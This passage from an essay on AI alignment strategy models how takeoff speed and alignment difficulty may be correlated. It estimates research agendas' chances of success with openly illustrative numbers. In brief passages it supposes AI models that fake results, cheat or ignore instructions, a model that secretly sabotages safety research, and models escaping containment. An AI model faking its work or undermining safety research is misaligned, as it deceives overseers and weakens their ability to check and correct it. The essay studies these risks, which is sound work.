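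The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent. The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own way of answering the question. However, a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

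In the two studies, the same model did well at alignment work with a reliable score and badly at open-ended AI research. This suggests that the important division may be between measurable and open-ended work rather than between alignment and capability research. The returns in each field would then depend on how much of its work is measurable. However, two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

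Suppose that 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research can be scored reliably, and that AI does this part ten times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Capability research then goes 3.6 times as fast and alignment research only 1.6 times. If AI later becomes equally good at the open-ended part, both go ten times as fast. The gap would be widest while AI is much better at the scorable part than the open-ended part, which is roughly where today's models are. Nobody has measured the two shares, but the share is probably smaller for alignment, because nobody has a test for whether an AI would behave well if it could take over.

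Capability research is not fully measurable either. OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. This fits Shah's view that capability research also involves judgement.

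### When unreliable AI slows capability research

A slow takeoff could also be a result of hard alignment. If AI models often cheat, invent results or ignore instructions, a company can't leave them to do its research unsupervised. People have to check the work, so capabilities rise more slowly. This could happen even if small experiments generalise well, and without any visible disaster or decision to pause.

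Last August, after OpenAI restricted its most capable models to more secure systems, the computing power used for training experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Work on the most capable models slowed, while the total amount of experimentation hardly changed. OpenAI says it can't assume that progress in alignment will keep pace, so it isn't counting on this kind of slowdown to be enough.

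Some kinds of misalignment also slow takeoff much more than others. A model that fakes its results wastes capability researchers' time, so companies have a strong reason to fix the problem. Greenblatt leaves such fixes out of his 5% figure because he expects companies to make them anyway. A model that did honest work on capabilities but secretly undermined safety research would not slow takeoff at all. If it was better at capability research than its predecessors, takeoff would speed up, and alignment would be harder than anyone at the company realised.

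## What does the correlation do to an agenda's chance of success?

To estimate an agenda's chance of success, list the possible combinations of difficulty and available time. For each one, estimate how likely the agenda is to succeed there, multiply by the probability of that combination, and add up the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{h,\,t} P(h, t)\,P(\text{success} \mid h, t)$$

The correlation affects only *P*(*h*, *t*), the probability that alignment has difficulty *h* and the time available is *t*. Two people can therefore agree on how an agenda would do for every combination of difficulty and time and still disagree about its overall chance of success.

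Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be slow or fast, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. An agenda that relies on trial and error might have these chances of success:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 90% | 10% |
| Fast takeoff | 10% | 2% |

The numbers are illustrative. If difficulty and time are independent, each combination has a probability of 25%, and the agenda's overall chance is 28%.

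### Counting time twice

The 28% already includes the worlds where takeoff is fast, so halving it to 14% because a slow takeoff is only 50% likely would count that risk twice. If takeoff is slow, the agenda has a 50% chance of success. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of a slow takeoff gives 25 percentage points, and the fast worlds add three more.

If someone's estimate of difficulty would change if researchers had another fifty years, it already includes the deadline. Multiplying that estimate by the chance of having enough time would count the deadline twice.

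Even without double counting, an estimate of the agenda's chance of success in a slow takeoff can be wrong. The chance is 50% only if takeoff speed is unrelated to alignment difficulty. It is 74% if alignment is easy in 80% of slow worlds, and 26% if alignment is easy in only 20% of them.

### Averaging too early

Another mistake is to replace an uncertain quantity with its average before doing the calculation. In the earlier example of repeated attempts at a fix, allowing for the possibility that the approach could never work lowered the chance of success over twelve rounds from 93% to 50%, even though the average chance per round was still 20%.

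Averaging the time causes a similar error. If 2 rounds and 22 rounds are equally likely, the average is still 12, but the 10 extra rounds in a long takeoff raise the chance of success by less than the 10 missing rounds in a short one lower it.

| What the researchers don't know | Chance of a working fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 20% per round, twelve rounds | 93% |
| Time: two or 22 rounds | 68% |
| Difficulty: 40% or 0% per round | 50% |
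| Both, independently | 41% |
| Both, with 80% of long takeoffs easy | 46% |
| Both, with 80% of long takeoffs hard | 36% |

In this example, the correlation raises or lowers the estimate by about five points, while ignoring the uncertainty in difficulty and time inflates it by more than fifty. Someone with limited time to improve an estimate should probably consider how uncertain the two are before considering how they are related.

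### Four kinds of world

Now suppose slow takeoffs tend to go with easy alignment, as the hidden-core argument implies. Slow-and-easy and fast-and-hard worlds each have a probability of 40%, while slow-and-hard and fast-and-easy worlds each have 10%. Takeoff is still equally likely to be slow or fast, and alignment is still equally likely to be easy or hard.

The correlation raises the trial-and-error agenda's chance of success from 28% to 39%. The agenda requires both a slow takeoff and easy alignment, and the correlation makes them more likely to occur together.

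The correlation hurts an agenda that needs either easy alignment or a slow takeoff, but not both. Suppose an agenda succeeds in 90% of slow-and-easy worlds, 80% of slow-and-hard ones, 80% of fast-and-easy ones and 5% of fast-and-hard ones. Its chance of success is 64% if difficulty and time are independent, but 54% if alignment tends to be easy when takeoff is slow. The chance falls because either favorable condition can make up for the lack of the other, and the correlation makes it more likely that both are missing.

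If slow takeoffs tend to go with *hard* alignment, as Lifland's argument about returns to research implies, both effects reverse. Swapping the 40% and 10% lowers the chance of success to 17% for the agenda that needs both and raises it to 74% for the agenda that needs either.

A simple formula covers all these cases. Let *c* be the amount by which the probability of a slow-and-easy world exceeds 25%. Then the change from the independent case is

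$$\Delta P = c\,(p_{\text{slow, easy}} + p_{\text{fast, hard}} - p_{\text{slow, hard}} - p_{\text{fast, easy}})$$

where each *p* is the agenda's chance of success in that kind of world. If the expression in brackets is zero, the correlation makes no difference. This happens when a slow takeoff adds the same number of percentage points to the agenda's chance whether alignment is easy or hard.

Few people could defend a figure of 40% rather than 35% for slow-and-easy worlds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers use other tools for uncertainty besides asking experts for probabilities. One option is to report the whole range that the correlation could produce. If takeoff speed and difficulty are each split evenly, slow-and-easy worlds could have any probability from zero to 50%. The agenda that needs both conditions would then have a 10% to 46% chance of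 success, and the one that needs either would have about a 48% to 80% chance. In this case, the agenda that needs either is more likely to succeed whatever the correlation is.

### What different agendas depend on

Real agendas fit these patterns only roughly. The following percentages are illustrative, and the people working on each agenda would probably dispute them.

| Agenda | Slow, easy | Slow, hard | Fast, easy | Fast, hard |
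|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 90% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Interpretability | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Theory-first | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| AI-assisted, optimistic view | 90% | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The overall chances are:

| Agenda | Independent | Slow takeoffs tend to be easy | Slow takeoffs tend to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| Interpretability | 40% | 43% | 37% |
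| Theory-first | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AI-assisted, optimistic view | 64% | 54% | 74% |

The *empirical* agenda works by trial and error, which makes it the clearest case of an agenda that needs both slowness and ease.

Researchers need time to develop *interpretability* tools, but the tools are most useful in worlds where faults are hidden, so hard alignment hurts this agenda less. With these numbers, the correlation barely changes the agenda's chance of success.

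A *theory-first* agenda tries to understand how minds form and keep goals before anyone builds a dangerous one. If it can make progress without access to advanced AI, the length of takeoff affects it little, but it still depends on the number of years before takeoff, which may also be correlated with takeoff speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. A theorist might then have eleven years in total if a one-year takeoff starts in ten years, but only eight if a four-year takeoff starts in four.

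Theorists also need companies to use their results. One researcher suspects that companies would go ahead with far easier methods that work only in a slow takeoff, even if good theoretical work was under way. If so, the estimates of the theory-first agenda's chance of success in a fast takeoff are too high.

People disagree most about the *AI-assisted* agenda, in which AI does much of the alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* presents the hopeful case as a dialogue. Bob worries that AI will speed up AI research so much that nobody will have time to solve alignment. Alice replies that AI could also speed up alignment research, perhaps by a similar amount. If she is right, the agenda needs only one of two conditions to hold. Either the problem is easy enough to solve during a fast takeoff, or takeoff is slow and the AIs have time to solve a hard problem.

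Sceptics can argue that the same plan needs both easy alignment and a slow takeoff. If alignment is hard, the first helpers may not be trustworthy, and if takeoff is fast, people may not have time to find out whether they are. If the plan does need both, its percentages would be much like the empirical agenda's, and the correlation's effect on it would reverse. So the correlation's effect on AI-assisted alignment depends on which description of the plan is closer to the truth.

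On the optimistic view, fast-and-hard worlds can also reduce the overall chance of success less than they seem to. Suppose companies have aligned AI that is better than people at safety research. Under one set of assumptions, it does the equivalent of three million years of labour per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed and a fifth of the labour going to alignment. In two months, that comes to 100,000 years of alignment labour, and each copy does about eight years of work. Disaster is then likely only if takeoff is *very* fast or alignment is *very* hard.

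If each of those has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 36%. If they always occur together, it is only 20%, and if they never do, it is 40%. Someone who holds this view should be slightly reassured by the claim that fast takeoffs go with hard alignment, because the more often the two occur together, the lower the chance of at least one.

### Should takeoff speed change what people work on?

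In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk*, Shlegeris argues that what people work on now should depend on how fast they expect takeoff to be. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research. Their job is to solve a technical problem, as in an ordinary research field. In a slow takeoff, many more industry researchers will work on many parts of the problem later, so people working early should look for the parts that industry will miss.

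Choosing a project therefore means predicting what other people will notice and when. Shlegeris came to think that companies would adopt simple versions of several well-known proposals without being told to. One was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Another was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which repeatedly uses a model to help people supervise the next one. He summed up his change of mind as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", a slogan he called slightly exaggerated.

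Wentworth disagreed that takeoff speed matters much to his own kind of work. Experiments on AI help in building a theory of how agents behave, but he thinks other agent-like systems already provide feedback about as good. He also expects some fatal problems to go unnoticed however long people iterate. Another participant answered that it is enough to give *some* probability to there being no such problems. Wentworth replied that it would be a miracle if there were exactly zero, and that the chance was too small to matter for strategy.

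Whether it would be miraculous to have zero such problems depends on how many you expect. If they arise independently and you expect one on average, the chance of none is 37%. If you expect three, it is 5%. So Wentworth's conclusion depends on expecting several, and isn't supported just by zero being one of many possible numbers.

If he is right about there being several, the empirical agenda has almost no chance in any of the four kinds of world, so neither the correlation nor takeoff speed matters to it. If he is wrong, his disagreement with Shlegeris is narrower. The other participant suggested that the crux was whether access to powerful pre-AGI systems would make time spent on alignment more productive. Such access could help empirical researchers but not theorists, and each group could reasonably choose its work without first agreeing about takeoff speed.

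### Labour needed and labour available

Dividing the world into easy and hard doesn't show how close a project comes to finishing. Suppose instead that the labour needed and the labour available can each be any positive amount, and that research succeeds if the labour available exceeds the labour needed.

Assume both are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve, and that each logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of 2.7 of the middle estimate. Let *g* be the average gap between the logarithm of labour available and that of labour needed, and *ρ* the correlation between the two logarithms. The chance of success is

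$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*. A gap of +1 means that the middle estimate of labour available is 2.7 times that of labour needed.

| Correlation *ρ* | Gap of +1 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 72% | 50% | 28% |
| 0 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |

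A positive correlation between the labour an agenda needs and the labour available pushes estimates of its chance of success away from 50%, because the difference between the two varies less when they rise and fall together. There are then fewer worlds where researchers who expect to finish with labour to spare fall short, and fewer where those who expect to fall short succeed. A negative correlation makes the difference vary more, which gives both optimists and pessimists reason to be less confident.

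The correlation between the labour alignment needs and the labour available is positive if poor returns to research make takeoff slow and alignment laborious, or if visible failures make companies slow down. It is negative if a hidden core of intelligence makes takeoff fast and alignment hard. It is also negative when slow takeoffs tend to be easy, because less labour is needed where more is available. This negative correlation raises the empirical agenda's chance of success from 28% to 39% and lowers the optimistic AI-assisted agenda's from 64% to 54%. Both move towards 50%, as the lognormal model would suggest, but the theory-first agenda stays at 30%, so not every agenda follows this pattern.

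The model also helps explain Lifland's claim that the correlation should make Greenblatt's estimate more extreme. In the thread under Raemon's essay, Greenblatt said he didn't really understand why. Lifland explained that slow takeoffs improve the outcome while hard alignment worsens it, so if they tend to occur together, more worlds end up near the middle.

Suppose that labour needed, which Greenblatt treated as fixed, is as uncertain as labour available. In the lognormal model, this alone lowers his 80% chance of success to 72%. Adding a correlation of +0.5 raises it back to 80%, whereas a correlation of −0.5 lowers it further, to 69%. So Lifland is right that a positive correlation makes the estimate more extreme, but only compared with an estimate that already includes uncertainty about difficulty. Greenblatt's original figure could be about right because he left out both this uncertainty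 and the correlation, and the two omissions offset each other.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A standard deviation of 1 is probably too confident for alignment. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, from the Global Priorities Project, covers research problems whose difficulty we don't know even to within an order of magnitude. His rough test for such problems is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. In the lognormal model above, the middle tenfold range has a 75% chance.

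The standard deviation for labour needed would have to be about 3 to meet his test. If the standard deviation for labour available stays at 1 and the gap is +1, the chance of success is 61% at a correlation of −0.5, 62% at zero and 65% at +0.5. So if people have very little idea how hard alignment is, the correlation barely changes the overall estimate.

Historical comparisons make such ignorance plausible. One rough estimate, made with the help of AI models, is that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, while developing rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. The same source estimates that AI safety has received around 10,000 person-years of work so far, though the figure could be a third of that or nearly three times as high. Nobody knows whether the work alignment requires will be closer to that for steam engines or for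 rocketry.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple approximation for such cases. Assume that success requires some threshold amount of work, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between *x* and *y* on a logarithmic scale. If people do a total of *z*, their chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose alignment needs between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years. Each doubling of the total researcher-years completed then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 20,000 to 40,000 or from two million to four million.

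But the correlation changes how much a doubling of labour helps if it comes from learning that takeoff is slow. Suppose research turns out to be less productive than expected, so that takeoff lasts long enough for twice the labour but alignment also needs twice as much. The whole range of labour that alignment might need doubles, and the gain disappears. If alignment needs only 1.4 times as much, the gain is five points. If the slow takeoff is a sign that there is no hidden core, and alignment needs only 0.7 times as much, the gain is fifteen points.

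Under the same approximation, if 100,000 researcher-years of work have not produced a solution, and researchers would have recognised one, then the lowest third of the range is ruled out. The chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 10% to 15%, because less of the range remains.

Alignment might also be impossible. If researchers started out 80% confident that it was possible, their failure should lower that confidence to about 73%. The next doubling then has an 11% chance of success. In practice, they would learn much more from their work than whether it had succeeded yet.

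The logarithmic rule doesn't suit every problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a heap of rubbish in your garden, where twice the money removes about twice the rubbish. Parts of alignment, such as checking thousands of training environments for mistakes, may be like this. Cotton-Barratt also notes that when a problem divides into smaller questions, one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty. A field could then answer most of its questions and still be almost as far from success as when it began.

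### What news about takeoff speed should change

In the lognormal model with equal spreads and a gap of zero, the chance of success is 50%. If researchers then learn that they will have 2.7 times as much labour as they expected, their chance rises to 84% when the correlation is zero. At a correlation of +0.5, it rises only to 72%, because they should now expect alignment to need more work. At −0.5, it rises to 96%.

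When difficulty is much more uncertain than time, good news about time can lower the chance of success. With a standard deviation of 3 for labour needed, a gap of +1 and a correlation of +0.5, the same discovery lowers the chance from 65% to 58%. It raises the estimate of labour needed by a factor of 4.5, which outweighs the gain in available labour.

This result shows why the correlation needs to be chosen with care. Lifland's argument gives reason to expect poor returns to raise labour needed and labour available by similar proportions, but no reason to expect labour needed to rise so much more. With these spreads, equal proportional rises correspond to a correlation of one third. Discovering that returns are poor then leaves the chance of success unchanged at 64%.

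Extra time that people create deliberately is different from extra time they discover they have. If governments agree to limit training for reasons unrelated to alignment, researchers gain time but learn nothing new about how hard alignment is. If companies pause because their models keep escaping, the pause helps just as much, but the escapes are also evidence that the problem is hard. Someone could therefore be right both to support the pause and to lower their estimate of the chance of success.

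### Agendas that fail together

Several agendas can fail in the same worlds, so their chances of success can't be combined as if they were independent. Suppose slow takeoffs tend to be easy, so the empirical agenda has a 39% chance of success and the optimistic AI-assisted agenda 54%. If the two were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. The correct figure is 59%, even if their successes are independent within each kind of world, because in fast-and-hard worlds the chance that at least one succeeds is only 7%.

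One commentator on AI strategy gives this as a reason for pessimism. Many people rely on a long list of unlikely ways for things to go well, such as a breakthrough in interpretability or a last-minute pause. The commentator grants that each could happen but refuses to add up their chances, because their failures seem correlated. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a similar concern about models with several layers of protection between humanity and catastrophe. He argues that if somebody has no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first seems to them.

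An agenda's overall chance of success is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing outcomes with and without extra work on a problem. If the AI-assisted agenda is already under way, adding the empirical one raises the chance of at least one success from 54% to 59%. Adding the theory-first agenda instead raises it to 64%, even though that agenda has only a 30% chance by itself. Most of its contribution comes from fast-and-hard worlds, where the other two nearly always fail.

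This supports Wentworth's preference for worlds where iteration fails, but it depends heavily on one made-up number, the theory-first agenda's 20% chance of success in fast-and-hard worlds. If that chance were only 2%, like the empirical agenda's, the theory-first agenda would add less than four points, and the empirical agenda would be the better addition. Theorists who argue that their work is neglected also have to show that it could succeed when time is short and alignment is hard.

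### Multiplying a chain of steps

The same issue arises in risk estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by Bates that was also posted online under the name Froolow, surveyed 42 people about Carlsmith's six-step model, which runs from someone building advanced AI to AI permanently disempowering humanity. Respondents' answers typically implied a risk between 10% and 50%. Bates nonetheless gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and thinks it more likely than not that the risk in our world is below 3%.

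The reasoning is that a catastrophe requires every step to happen, so one very unlikely step makes the catastrophe unlikely. If people are unsure how likely each step is, at least one step is very unlikely in many possible worlds. The risk may therefore be low in most worlds even if the average risk across them is substantial.

The size of this effect depends on whether the steps vary independently. Suppose there are six steps, and each is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% chance of happening. If the steps vary independently, 66% of worlds have a risk below 3%, and the average risk is 4.7%. If one hidden fact makes all six likely or all six unlikely, each step considered alone has the same odds as before, but only 50% of worlds have a risk below 3%, and the average risk is 27%.

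Bates does consider one possible correlation. Ten respondents expected advanced AI in 2070 or later, and Bates recognised that this might affect their other answers, for example because other disasters would have more time to happen. Their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's, so Bates kept the two groups together. But the comparison is small, with ten people against 32. It also tests whether people with long timelines answer differently from people with short ones, so it provides little evidence about correlation *within* one person's beliefs. Everybody in the survey could agree that fast takeoffs go with hard alignment, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

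Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who says that alignment is 40% likely to fail *given* a fast takeoff has already allowed for the connection. Combining one person's probability for one step with another person's for the next, or varying each step separately in a simulation, can break a connection that each person had included. Uncertainty about the model itself also matters, and a commenter thought that including it would raise the estimate substantially. But when a later essay let the solution to alignment and the catastrophe arrive in either order, the estimated risk fell by around a third.

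Bates's practical advice holds despite these objections. If some possible worlds are much more dangerous than others, finding out which kind we are in may be more useful than refining our estimate of the average danger. Given the correlation, evidence about takeoff speed is one way to find out.

### Where extra work matters most

Additional research changes the outcome only where researchers would otherwise have fallen just short. Having 10% more labour makes no difference if they would otherwise have twenty times what they need, or only a twentieth of it.

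In the lognormal model with equal spreads, 10% more labour raises the chance of success by roughly this many percentage points:

| Typical labour available, compared with labour needed | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2.7 times as much, or 1/2.7 as much | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 20 times as much, or a twentieth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

A positive correlation makes extra work more valuable when the two quantities are close and nearly worthless when they are far apart. Someone who accepts Lifland's argument and thinks the quantities are close therefore has an unusually strong reason to work on alignment. If they instead think alignment needs twenty times the available labour, they should look for ways to change the balance by much more than 10%, such as a long pause or a much easier target. The hidden-core argument makes the correlation negative,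 so even people who expect to fall far short have a little more reason to keep working, in case they have misjudged both quantities.

The table treats all labour as equally useful, but an empirical project with time for only two rounds of testing may gain far more from a pause long enough for a third than from 10% more researchers. And if industry solves most visible problems in a slow takeoff, as Shlegeris expects, joining that effort may add less than working on a fault that customers won't complain about.
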